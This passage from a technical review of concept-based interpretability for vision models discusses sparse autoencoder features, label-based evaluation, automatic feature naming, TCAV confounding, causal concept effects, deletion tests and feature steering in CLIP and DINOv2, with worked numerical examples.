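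Fel and colleagues checked this by hiding random parts of the images, using 8,000 masked versions for each explanation. The concept's score depended mainly on whether the animal was visible, and the concept disappeared when the animal was hidden. They call such concepts "Elsewhere" concepts and interpret them as a kind of logical statement that this patch isn't the rabbit, but there is a rabbit in the image.

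The masking is good evidence that these concepts depend on the animal, but the logical interpretation goes further than necessary. A transformer's attention copies information between patches, so a patch of grass can contain information about a rabbit elsewhere in the picture. Because the classifier averages over the patches, that information is as helpful in the grass as on the rabbit. This is enough to explain why such concepts are useful, though not why they are inactive on the animal itself.

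The finding matters for every method that locates concepts with a grid of scores, including ICE. The grid shows where the network stores information about a concept, which may not be the part of the image the information came from.

### Doubts about single directions

The linear representation hypothesis predicts that concept vectors will be nearly at right angles to each other and that only a few will be active at once. The DINOv2 dictionary fits this only partly:

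- Many concept vectors form clusters of similar directions. During training the dictionary moved further from right angles than the random vectors it started with.
- Some pairs point in almost opposite directions, such as white and black shirts, or vertical and horizontal lines. SAE scores can't be negative, so a single scale needs one entry for each end.
- Three concepts, for the left, right and bottom of the image, are active across the whole dataset, so they aren't sparse.

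The clusters are weaker evidence than they appear, because the method may produce them. Averages of real activations tend to be more alike than unconstrained vectors. In *Archetypal SAE*, the two most similar vectors in the relaxed archetypal dictionary for DINOv2 had a similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for the TopK SAE. Fel and colleagues also note that an SAE may put more entries in directions where activations vary more.

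Their other evidence doesn't depend on an SAE. Within one photograph, patch activations change smoothly across objects and lie close to a space with only a few dimensions. A handful of separate concepts switching on and off would produce sharper jumps. The smooth pattern remained after the researchers removed the directions that encode position, so the patches' positions alone don't explain it.

This is compatible with the nearly right angles that Uselis and colleagues measured between different properties. Vectors for rabbit and fox could still be similar, because both are values of the same property.

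SAEs may also miss the smooth structure because they treat every patch separately. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, 2026) point out that shuffling an image's patches wouldn't change an SAE's training objective. On DINOv2, they found that entries often leave holes in the objects they should cover, while other entries cover the missing patches. Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits each concept score into a part that should agree with neighbouring patches and a part for local detail. It recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. On DINOv2, its concepts covered regions more evenly, but it reconstructed fine detail less well.

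### Concepts as mixtures of landmarks

Fel and colleagues propose that a DINOv2 activation is a sum of several mixtures, each a weighted average of a few landmarks of one kind. The activation for a patch of fur might add together a mixture of animals that is mostly rabbit, a mixture of colours that is mostly brown and a mixture of textures that is mostly fluffy. They call this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, after the Minkowski sum, the mathematical term for adding regions together.

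For example, suppose the animal landmarks are (4, 0) for rabbit and (0, 4) for fox, and brown is (1, 1). A brown patch that is three-quarters rabbit and one-quarter fox has the activation

0.75 × (4, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 4) + (1, 1) = (4, 2)

If the concept "rabbit" were a direction, moving an activation further along it would always make the activation more rabbit-like. If the concept is instead a landmark, an activation is most rabbit-like at the landmark, and moving beyond it leaves the region that the network uses. An analyst would therefore measure how close an activation is to a landmark instead of how far it extends along a vector.

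The theoretical argument is based on how attention works. Each attention head computes a weighted average of vectors from the image's patches, and the layer adds the results of its heads. Fel and colleagues prove that the output is a sum of mixtures. But the averaged vectors come from the current image, whereas the hypothesis requires landmarks that stay the same for all images. The proof also doesn't cover the nonlinear network in each transformer layer.

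The experiments are suggestive at best, and the researchers themselves call them preliminary:

- A straight line between two activations quickly leaves the region where real activations lie, while a path through a chain of neighbouring activations stays close to it. This is evidence against simple straight-line structure, but a path through real activations will always stay close to real activations.
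- Mixtures of only ten landmarks rebuilt the patches of an image at least as accurately as the SAE. However, the method chose ten new landmarks for each image, while the SAE had to use one dictionary for all of them.
- When the researchers grouped landmarks by how often they were active together, distinct blocks appeared, as the hypothesis predicts. Other structures could produce blocks too.

The case against treating every concept as a separate direction is therefore stronger than the case for this particular replacement. MCD already allowed a concept to have several directions, and Bhalla and colleagues' curved structures are another possibility.

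If the hypothesis is right, it also creates a new difficulty for discovery methods, because the same region of activations can be a sum of mixtures in more than one way. For instance, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles and also the sum of three line segments. Activations that fill a hexagon could therefore come from two properties with three landmarks each or three properties with two each, and no analysis of that layer's activations alone could determine which. Fel and colleagues suggest also using the attention weights and the activations of earlier layers, which contain information about the separate mixtures before the network adds them.

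## Checking sparse autoencoder features against labelled concepts

An SAE entry, which researchers usually call a feature, may not be a reliable stripe detector even if the ten photographs that score highest on it all show birds with striped breasts. It may be inactive on most striped birds and weakly active on fences and ferns. The top images can't rule out either problem, because they are a tiny sample of the images that activate the feature and include none that fail to activate it. Researchers can check for both problems using photographs in which people have already labelled the concept.

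Two numbers describe how well a feature fits a label. Precision is the share of the images activating the feature that show the concept. Recall is the share of the images showing the concept that activate the feature. Suppose 100 of 1,000 bird photographs show a striped breast, and a feature is active on 50 photographs, 40 of which show one. Its precision is 40/50 = 0.8 and its recall is 40/100 = 0.4. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low:

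F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it is 0.53. The feature misses 60 of the 100 striped birds, even though its ten top images may all be striped.

### Matching features to labels

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) applied this test to two labelled collections. CUB has labels for 312 attributes of birds, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO has labels for 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes. They trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 features, on whole-image embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2. The types were TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. They counted a feature as active if its score was above zero.

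The simplest match for a label is the single feature with the highest F1. But an SAE may split a concept between several features, so the researchers also matched each label to a group of up to three:

1. Pick the feature that best fits the label, using a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision.
2. Stop counting the images it covers as examples of the concept, and pick the feature that best fits the remaining examples.
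3. Treat the concept as present if any feature in the group is active, and stop when another feature no longer raises the group's F1.

Precision matters more here because a later feature can detect striped birds the first one missed, but it can't remove the first one's false positives. Suppose a second feature is active on 40 other photographs, 35 of them striped. The group is then active on 90 photographs, 75 of them striped, which gives a precision of 0.83, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.79.

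A larger dictionary will contain better matches by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the F1 of an untrained SAE of the same size. Groups of features matched the labels better than single features for every type of SAE. For Matryoshka SAEs on COCO, groups of up to ten features scored 0.34 higher than the untrained SAE with a dictionary of 256 and 0.40 higher with one of 2,048. All the SAEs still scored well below linear classifiers trained on the same embeddings and labels, so the embeddings contained information about these concepts that the features did not isolate.

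No type of SAE was best throughout. On CLIP's embeddings of birds, Matryoshka matched the labels best with 256 features and BatchTopK with 512, while TopK kept improving up to 2,048 and JumpReLU up to 4,096. On COCO, larger dictionaries generally matched the labels at least as well as smaller ones.

### Changing one thing in the picture

A feature can match a label because it responds to something that usually appears with the concept. In one TopK SAE, the top four images for the feature that best matched "sports ball" all showed tennis, but one had neither the label nor a visible ball. The feature may be responding to courts or rackets.

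To separate such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. For birds, it changed one attribute, such as a solid breast to a spotted one. For COCO, it removed one kind of object and left the rest of the scene. After discarding failed edits, they had 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. They then checked whether the features matched to the added attribute switched on and those matched to the removed one switched off:

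edit score = (change for the added concept) − (change for the removed concept)

Suppose the "spotted" features are active in 20% of the pictures before the edit and 70% after it, and the "solid" features in 80% before and 50% after. The score is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8, out of a possible 2. For COCO, where the edits only remove objects, the maximum is 1.

Untrained SAEs scored close to zero. For trained SAEs, matching the labels better didn't always improve the edit score. On CLIP's embeddings of birds, larger TopK dictionaries matched the labels better, but their edit scores peaked early and then dropped sharply, while JumpReLU's stayed roughly level. On COCO, the edit scores for TopK and BatchTopK fell beyond about 500 to 1,000 features. Matryoshka's edit scores kept rising up to 2,048 features but were lower overall. The declines were mostly milder with DINOv2.

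Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes for this reason. But the problem on the bird images may be too little data. BatchTopK and Matryoshka became worse at reconstructing test images as the dictionaries grew, which is a sign of overfitting. Overfitting doesn't explain the COCO result, where reconstruction improved with size. Still, results from dictionaries trained on one modest collection are weak evidence about the DINOv2 dictionary of 32,000 concepts, which was trained on far more photographs.

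The edits also affected features that should have stayed the same. Feature groups for unedited attributes switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for COCO. One in five is a lot for an edit meant to change one attribute, although the paper calls this low. Faulty edits may explain some of these changes, because reviewers rejected 11% of sampled bird pairs that had passed the automatic check.

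### One object, several features

Groups of features may do better than single features because SAEs often split one concept across several features. Mencattini and colleagues attribute part of this to training, which treats each patch separately. If six patches in a row show grass, one feature could be active on all six, or two features could alternate from patch to patch. Both solutions use one feature per patch, so if they reconstruct the activations equally well, ordinary SAE training does not favour the first, even though it is the only one a person would recognise as "grass".

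The activations of patches in a picture are related, so an objective that treats patches as independent is hard to justify. In DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predict its activation better than the same number of patches chosen at random from the same picture. The layout of the patches therefore contains information beyond what the picture as a whole shows.

Spatial-SAE uses this information by estimating the shared part of a patch's concept scores from the neighbouring patches, without looking at the patch itself. A second set of features then explains what is left. During training, the shared part incurs a penalty for differences between neighbours:

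penalty ∝ Σ (score at one patch − score at its neighbour)²

The sum runs over all features and all pairs of neighbours. If an active feature scores 1, the single grass feature adds nothing. The two alternating features together add 10, because each changes five times along the row. The second set of features instead favours contrast between neighbours.

The researchers tested the method on ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have outlined and labelled each region. For each class, they took the best feature's F1 as a percentage of the F1 of a linear classifier trained on the labels. This percentage rose from 57.5% to 65.4% for TopK SAEs, and it also rose for the other three types of SAE. But the share of variance explained fell by 0.11 for the broadest patterns and 0.37 for the finest detail.

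These labels suit Spatial-SAE well because its penalty favours outlined regions. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also gave the features better ratings for readability, but it would be useful to know whether people agree.

### Concepts without sharp borders

A concept can also break up along its range of values, as with the circle of hues. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent such a curved structure:

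- Capture: the same small group of features is active for every hue, and their scores together give the position on the circle.
- Shattering: each feature covers its own stretch of the circle, with almost no overlap.
- Dilution: many features overlap, and no small group is enough to rebuild the whole circle.

The researchers built synthetic data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. SAEs captured the shapes best when about four features could be active at a time, and did worse with fewer or more. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found mostly dilution. Among the features for years, some responded to the last digit, and so were active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Looking at one of these features alone would give a poor idea of how the model represents time.

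A sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature can score poorly against labels merely because people and the SAE divide a continuous property, such as hue, at different points. Suppose people call a 60° stretch of the hue circle "red", and a feature covers an equally wide stretch that starts 30° further round, towards orange. If all hues are equally common, half of the images that activate the feature are "red" and half of the "red" images activate it. Its F1 is therefore 0.5, although it responds to a regular range of colours.

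Bhalla and colleagues suggest interpreting features in groups. They find these groups by measuring which features tend to be active together and which tend not to be, after accounting for how often each is active. In Llama, this recovered groups for colour and temperature, and one nobody had looked for, about the uncertainty of scientific measurements. They consider the method a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the groups less distinct. Their experiments don't show how well it would work on a vision model. Spatial-SAE addresses a different problem, since it could give every patch of an orange the same feature and still divide the hues between many features.

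### Measures that need no labels

Most photo datasets have no detailed labels, so researchers often judge SAEs by their structure instead. If the linear representation hypothesis is right, a sparse dictionary with nearly perpendicular vectors should also be interpretable.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues tested whether these properties occur together. They trained 27 SAEs with 12,288 features each, one for every combination of three SAE types, three vision models and three sets of photographs. The SAE types were TopK, MP and one with a sparsity penalty. MP adds features one at a time, each explaining what the previous ones left over.

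Their main measure of readability is how well a description of a feature predicts where it is active. They divided each picture into a 4-by-4 grid and had one model caption each square. They then gave Gemma, a language model, the captions and the feature's scores for five top images, meaning those that activate the feature most, and Gemma proposed a concept. Gemma next predicted the feature's scores for five other top images and five random ones, using only that concept and the new images' captions. The measure is the correlation between the predicted and actual scores. A second measure, the monosemanticity score, is higher when the images that activate a feature resemble each other. The table shows averages over the nine SAEs of each type.

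| SAE type | Features active per patch | Predictability from the description | Monosemanticity score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a penalty | 50% | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| MP | 0.8% | 0.35 | 0.006 |

MP came first on one measure and last on the other. Across all 27 SAEs, the two measures did not correlate strongly with each other or with reconstruction, sparsity or the angles between vectors. Sparser SAEs tended to have more similar pairs of vectors, the opposite of what the hypothesis suggests. Nearly all the SAEs explained at least 90% of the variance in the activations, so accurate reconstruction did not guarantee readable features.

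This is a weak test of the hypothesis. An SAE with about 6,000 features active on every patch isn't sparse in any useful sense. Sparsity also took only three values, one for each type, so its correlations mostly compare three methods that differ in other ways too. The paper's formula for the monosemanticity score is also flawed, because it averages over all pairs of images, including those that don't activate the feature. Features that respond to rare things therefore get low scores. A feature that is fully active on ten identical images out of 1,000 would score only 0.00009. Klotz and colleagues separately found that a monosemanticity score hardly distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

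The description-based measure looks more useful. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, the score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so it depends on the content of the pictures. They also compared their scores with published ones of about 0.15 for a text model and 0.65 for a protein model, but these came from different data and much larger language models. Neither comparison shows whether SAE features are more readable than the vision models' own neurons. In a survey of only two features and 14 images, people's scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). A low score may also result from the captions, which leave out much of what is in a picture. The study is a good reason not to judge an SAE by one number, but it doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true.

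### Naming features automatically

Working directly from images avoids the information loss that comes with captions. In the Microsoft Research study *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) compared ways of doing this on computer-generated faces, microscope images of tumour tissue and satellite photographs. They showed GPT-4.1 a set of images that activated a feature and a set that didn't, and asked for the one visual pattern that distinguished them. GPT-4.1 then received only the proposed name and up to 200 new images, half of which activated the feature, and judged whether the name applied to each. The score is the F1 between these judgments and the feature's actual activity. Guessing scores about 50%.

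Showing 24 example images of each kind instead of one raised the average score on all three sets, from 48.2% to 60.9% for faces, from 64.3% to 68.1% for tissue and from 63.4% to 69.7% for satellite images.

The choice of examples also mattered, and the usual practice of looking at the top images did poorly. For tissue, the most strongly activating images gave a score of 63.6%, compared with 69.9% for images drawn at random from the top 60% of those that activate the feature. For satellite images, the scores were 65.0% and 71.2% (with the top 50%). One feature for pale staining was most active on empty slides, which are pale but a poor guide to what the feature detects in tissue. The generated faces had few such outliers, and a sample from the top 20% worked well.

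The researchers used random images for contrast, and also tried images made by an image generator to differ from the examples only in the feature.

| Contrasting images | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.0% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Random | 65.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Generated | 67.2% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

Generated contrasts helped slightly with faces, where one can remove a hat without changing the rest of the image. They hurt results on the other two sets, probably because it is unclear what a picture of open water should look like without the water. The layout of the images also changed results by a few points. Grids worked best for faces, and separate images worked best for the other sets.

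For directions trained on 14 known facial attributes, the generated names scored 85.2%, close to the 88.2% for the true names. Some were still wrong. For example, the direction for dark hair was named "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)". Of the 512 SAE features for faces, 281 didn't reach 75% with either random or generated contrasts.

The scores are also too high for names of rare concepts, because half of the test images activate the feature. Suppose a name applies to 80% of the images that activate a feature and 10% of those that don't. Its precision on the test is 0.8/0.9 = 0.89. If only one image in 100 activates the feature in ordinary use, precision falls to about 0.07.

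A wrong name can also score well because the concept it names often appears alongside the true one. Meissen and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions, the expected score is the feature's F1 for the true concept times the overlap between the true and named concepts. If a feature detects tennis balls with an F1 of 0.95, and 90% of pictures with tennis balls show a court and vice versa, then the name "tennis court" scores 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.86. An analyst would see the same score if the name were right but the feature were somewhat unreliable.

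### When a feature disagrees with the labels

A feature that matches no label can still be useful, because the purpose of discovery is to find concepts that nobody thought to list. In the tissue images, for instance, one feature was named "Blurred tissue architecture" with a score of 95%. Blur is a fault in the images, so a pathologist's list of tissue types would probably not include it, but anyone using the model would want to know about it.

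Labels can also be wrong or too narrow. Klotz and colleagues found that three of the four top images for the features matching "orange upperparts" lacked the label but showed birds with orange underparts. The features seem to detect orange on any part of a bird. One top image for "striped breast" showed stripes but was labelled incorrectly. DINOv2's "Elsewhere" concepts would match an outline of the animal even less well, because they are active everywhere except on the animal.

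People are good at finding a pattern in a handful of pictures after the fact, so they can explain almost any mismatch between a feature and a labelled concept as the discovery of a new concept. To show that the discovery is real, an analyst should state the new concept first and then test it on new images, with labels from people who haven't seen the feature's scores. If the feature detects orange anywhere on a bird, the label "orange bird" should give it much higher precision than "orange upperparts" did, and recall should not be low. Repeating the procedure on an untrained sparse autoencoder would show how often a plausible name fits by chance.

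Rival explanations of a feature can be tested on images that contain one proposed concept but not the other. For the tennis feature, these could be courts without balls and balls on a beach, or pairs of images that are identical except that the ball has been edited out of one. If the feature is active on an empty court but not on a ball on the beach, it isn't a ball detector, however well it matches the "ball" label. If no proposed concept passes such tests, the feature remains unexplained, and it is too early to call it a discovery.

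The defence is weaker for concepts that a dictionary misses. If a linear classifier can find a labelled concept in the embeddings but no small group of features can, the embeddings contain the information and the SAE has failed to isolate it. Rarity explains some of these failures. For example, few birds in CUB have "purple underparts", and none of the four top images of the matched features showed the attribute. Rarity is a much less convincing explanation for failures on common attributes with reliable labels.

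## Testing whether the model uses a concept: interventions

An SAE feature can match its label on every photograph and still have no effect on the model's output. To find out whether the model uses the concept, researchers have to intervene by changing only that concept and checking whether the output changes.

### A colour that predicts the answer without affecting it

Suppose a collection has 50 cubes, 45 of them red and 5 blue, and 50 spheres, 5 of them red and 45 blue. A model sorts the objects by shape alone and makes no mistakes, so repainting an object doesn't change the model's answer. The model still answers "cube" for 90% of the red objects and 10% of the blue ones. Colour predicts the answer only because it is correlated with shape in this collection, a problem that statisticians call confounding.

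TCAV can make the same mistake. Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for red and −1 for blue, the second is 1 for a cube and −1 for a sphere, and the "cube" score equals the second number. The mean activation of the red objects is (1, 0.8), because (45 − 5)/50 = 0.8, and the mean of the blue objects is (−1, −0.8). Subtracting the blue mean from the red mean is a quick way to get a concept vector for red, and it gives (2, 1.6). A small step along this vector changes shape as well as colour, so the "cube" score rises for every image and the TCAV score is 1. TCAV's significance test wouldn't catch this, because it only rejects scores close to 0.5.

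The original version of TCAV trains a linear classifier instead of subtracting means, and the classifier would give the right answer here. The first number separates red from blue perfectly, so the classifier with the widest gap between the two groups gives the second number no weight. Its vector is (1, 0), and the "cube" score doesn't change in that direction.

Real activations are noisier. If some red objects are hard to tell from blue ones, a colour classifier makes fewer errors by also using shape, because 90% of the cubes are red. For example, with random noise of standard deviation 0.5 in both numbers, a standard method called linear discriminant analysis returns a direction of about (8, 2.6). The "cube" score rises along this direction too, though less steeply for a step of the same length. TCAV counts only the sign of the change, so the TCAV score is 1 again.

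An analyst who supplies the concept pictures can avoid the problem by using equal numbers of cubes and spheres in each colour. The difference between the means is then (2, 0). Discovery methods allow less control because their examples come from the model's own data, where concepts occur together.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, proposed measuring the effect of a concept by changing it directly. One of them, Been Kim, had led the work on TCAV. For a concept *C* and a classifier *f*, they define

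CaCE = E[ f(image) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(image) | do(C = 0) ]

E is an average over images. The "do" means that someone sets the concept to present or absent and holds the other concepts fixed. Without the "do", the formula would compare images that happen to contain the concept with images that don't. For red and the answer "cube", that comparison gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while CaCE is 0.

The definition assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which fails for concepts that exclude each other. It also requires images that differ in only one respect, which are rare. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that generates an image from a random code and a set of labels. They generated two images from each code, one with the concept label on and one with it off, and averaged the difference in the classifier's output across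 the pairs.

To check the estimates, they needed images in which they could change the concept themselves. One set showed horizontal and vertical bars in red or green, and the classifier had to recognise the orientation. Another had an object pasted into photographs of bathrooms and showers. The third contained celebrities' faces labelled male or female. For these, they changed hair colour with a separate image generator, StarGAN, and treated its output as the reference. They varied how often the concept appeared in each class to control how useful it was for predicting the class.

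| Images and concept | Share with the concept in the two classes | Reference CaCE | Estimated CaCE | Simple comparison | TCAV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bars, red | 60%, 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, red | 99%, 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars, red | 99%, 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Scenes, pasted object | 60%, 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Scenes, pasted object | 99%, 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
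| Faces, blonde hair | 60%, 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Faces, blonde hair | 99%, 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The estimates are close to the reference in every row, while the simple comparison is always too high. TCAV's scores are on a different scale, where a meaningless direction scores about 0.5, so 0.76 is less wrong than it looks. A more serious problem is that TCAV's score can't distinguish a classifier that ignores colour from one that depends on it, which makes it of little use for this question. In one more set of bars, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0 there, the same as in the 99% and 1% case, but the true effect was 0 in one case and 0.58 in the other.

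The results also show that a strong correlation in the training data doesn't always lead a classifier to use a concept. With enough training images, the classifier ignored colour at 90% and 10%. For the scenes, the researchers had to choose two rooms that are easy to confuse, because the classifier learned to ignore the pasted object when the rooms were more distinct. So the number of jerseys in ACE's basketball photographs couldn't show whether the network used them.

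In a fourth experiment, each handwritten digit had a typical colour. The estimates were within about 0.003 of the true effect at all seven strengths of this bias, while the simple comparison overstated it by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. A large classifier relied more on colour than a small one did.

### When the image generator changes too much

The main weakness of CaCE is that it relies on the generator to change only the chosen concept. The generator learns from the same biased images as the classifier, so it may learn the same correlations. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a generator that adds cars when it is meant to add bicycles. Suppose that, in the collection of cubes and spheres, making an object blue also turns a cube into a sphere in 20% of the generated pairs. The model that looks only at shape would then appear to have a colour effect of 0.2. CaCE can also underestimate an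 effect if the generator leaves traces of the old colour and the classifier responds to them.

They propose two checks. One treats the class itself as the concept, which should have a large effect. For the coloured digits, the estimated effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. The other gives each image a dummy label by coin toss, which should have no effect, and the estimate was 0.003. They point out that passing these checks doesn't prove an estimate right, although failing them suggests it is badly wrong. The coin toss is also an easy check to pass, because the label isn't correlated with anything the generator could change by mistake.

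Another version of the method starts from a real image, finds its code and generates a copy with the concept switched. This measures the concept's effect on a particular photograph. One classifier was trained on faces where 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. It gave one picture a 0.88 probability of showing a woman, but gave a generated copy without the glasses only 0.40. On the bars, however, this version estimated an effect of only 0.30 when the true effect was 0.58. It compares a real image with a generated one, so any other difference between them also affects the result.

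For language models, researchers can ask people to write the missing counterparts. *CEBaB* (2022) provides pairs of texts that differ in one concept and compares the actual change in a model's predictions with the change an explanation method predicts. Most of the methods tested, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP, did no better than a simple baseline. This is only indirect evidence about vision models, but it suggests the problem isn't limited to coloured bars.

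### Changing pixels, activations or weights

CaCE requires labels for the concept, because the generator has to learn what to change. A discovered concept usually comes without labels, so researchers mostly rely on deletion tests, like those used to compare importance rankings. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, describe the idea behind these tests as removing the "cause" to force the model to change its decision. Kumar and Ahuja show that every discovery method they reviewed does this differently:

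| Where the change takes place | How the methods remove a concept |
| --- | --- |
| Pixels | ACE paints its segments grey, MCD fills them with plausible content, and HU-MCD masks them |
| Activations | CRAFT sets the concept score to zero and rebuilds the activation |
| Weights | CDISCO sets the weights associated with the concept to zero |

CDISCO finds concept vectors with a factorisation related to PCA. It also tests them by painting pixels grey and counting the classes that lose more than 80% of their accuracy.

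Changing the pixels tests the whole model and doesn't depend on having the right concept vector, but it is hard to remove a concept such as "striped" or "wide-angle" from a photograph without changing much else. Changing the activations can target such concepts, and researchers can choose exactly how much of a vector to remove. However, this tests only the layers that come afterwards, and its accuracy depends on how well the vector represents the concept.

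The cubes and spheres show how serious this last limitation is. Suppose an analyst believes that the confounded vector (2, 1.6) stands for red and removes it from the activation of a red cube, (1, 1). The part of the activation along the vector is about (1.10, 0.88), so removing it leaves (−0.10, 0.12). The "cube" score falls from 1 to 0.12, and the analyst concludes that the model depends on redness. But the score fell because the intervention removed most of the shape component. Repainting the cube would have exposed the error, since that changes the activation to (−1, 1) and leaves the score at 1. An intervention on activations therefore shows that the model uses a direction, but not that the direction stands for the concept the analyst assigned to it.

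Changing the weights affects every image, so it can show how much a class as a whole relies on a concept. At the last layer, it can give the same result as changing the activations. If *v* is a unit-length concept vector, removing it from the class weights *w* or from the activation *a* lowers the logit by the same amount, (a · v)(w · v). In earlier layers, many classes may use the same weights, and a drop in accuracy may come from damage that has little to do with the concept.

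### Two objections to deletion

Kumar and Ahuja argue that deletion tests are an unreliable way to judge explanations. Their first objection is that nobody knows how to delete a concept properly. The usual method is to set the concept's value to zero, which is correct only if this removes the whole concept and leaves the others intact. If colour is coded as 1 for red and −1 for blue, zero means a value halfway between red and blue, which may not occur anywhere in the data, rather than "no colour". NMF scores can't be negative, so a score of zero does mean that the vector adds nothing. But if the dictionary contains near-duplicates, such as ACE's three kinds of ocean surface, deleting one leaves most of the concept in place.

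The second objection is that the altered input may be unlike anything the model has seen. A large network can behave erratically on such inputs, so its output may drop for reasons unrelated to the concept. Kumar and Ahuja cite work on heatmaps in which researchers exploited this by changing a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs so that explanations no longer revealed its dependence on an undesirable feature. The model still relied on that feature for realistic inputs. The same problem arises inside the network, because removing a concept may leave an activation that no photograph would produce.

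One remedy is to average the output over the values that the concept might take, instead of setting the concept to zero. For the red cube, this means averaging over a red cube and a blue one, so the model never receives an impossible colour. With many concepts, however, the number of combinations to average over is huge. Another remedy is to restrict the test to realistic changes, but this requires an accurate model of realistic inputs. Such a model has the same weakness as the generator in CaCE.

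A simpler remedy is to compare the deletion with other changes of the same size. If removing "blue feathers" lowers the logit for blue jay by 5 and removing other vectors of equal length lowers it by 0.3 on average, strange inputs alone are a poor explanation for the difference. This comparison usually uses random directions, but they are a weak control. Kůr and colleagues found that the class scores of a ResNet-50 responded only weakly to most directions of reconstruction error, so removing a concept vector could have a larger effect than removing a random one merely because the concept vector lies in a part of activation space to which the network is sensitive. A stricter control is to remove another concept that is equally active in the same image, such as the bird's grey belly.

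These controls answer much of the second objection but not the first, because a vector that mixes colour and shape would pass them easily. Kumar and Ahuja prefer to leave the input unchanged and test whether a simple function of the concepts reproduces the output. That avoids both objections, but in the collection of cubes and spheres, a function that used only colour would match the model's output 90% of the time.

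### Switching off SAE features

A sparse autoencoder makes interventions on activations easy, because each feature has its own score and vector. To change the score of one feature from u to u′, one adds the difference to the original activation:

a′ = a + (u′ − u)v

For example, setting a score of 2 to zero subtracts 2v from the activation. The rest of the activation stays the same, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct.

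In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Stevens and colleagues suppress SAE features to test guesses about what a model relies on. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the next-to-last layer of CLIP, and a linear classifier that identified 200 bird species from CLIP's output with 79.9% accuracy. When they selected the wing in a photograph of a blue jay, the SAE returned a feature whose top images showed blue feathers. Suppressing this feature changed the prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. Suppressing a "yellow feathers" feature changed the prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, and suppressing a feature for black chest markings changed it from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler, which lacks those markings.

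These changes make sense to anyone who knows birds, which is encouraging because an arbitrary disturbance could have produced any of 200 species. But the paper presents a handful of examples and reports no effect sizes or tests with random directions. Even a small effect can change the label. If the logits for blue jay and nutcracker were 5.1 and 5.0, lowering the blue jay logit by 0.2 would swap them. The nutcracker may already have been the classifier's second choice, in which case almost anything that weakened "blue jay" would have had the same result.

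Stevens and colleagues ran a similar test on DINOv2, with a linear model that labels each patch of a scene. When they suppressed a "sand" feature in every patch, the labels of the sand patches changed to "earth, ground" and "water", while the labels elsewhere hardly changed. They take this as evidence that features can change independently. If suppressing a feature means setting it to zero, part of this result is automatic, because doing so changes nothing in patches where the feature is already inactive, such as patches of sky.

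In another example, suppressing a "car" feature also removed a van. The feature evidently covers more than its name suggests, which shows that an intervention can add information to a set of top images. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites this work to support the point that coherent top images may not establish that a feature influences the model's behaviour. Klotz and colleagues edit the image and check whether the feature's activation changes, whereas Stevens and colleagues change the feature and check whether the output changes. A convincing case that a model uses a concept needs both tests.

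### Steering CLIP

In a larger study, *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) turned features up instead of off. They trained SAEs with 49,152 features on each layer of a CLIP model. They then set one feature's score to 150 in every patch (higher values made no further difference) and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their steerability score, based on the squared changes in probability, is close to 1 if a feature moves all the probability to one word and about 1/*n* if the feature spreads the probability evenly over *n* words.

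Of 12,000 features in a late layer, 1,322 (11%) scored above 0.1, and about 100 of these were almost perfectly steerable. A "dragon" feature made CLIP choose "dragon" whatever the picture showed, while an "apache" feature spread the probability over helicopter-related words. Most features had a diffuse effect or almost no effect. The score doesn't account for what the words mean, so a feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would count as just as specific as one that promoted two kinds of carrot.

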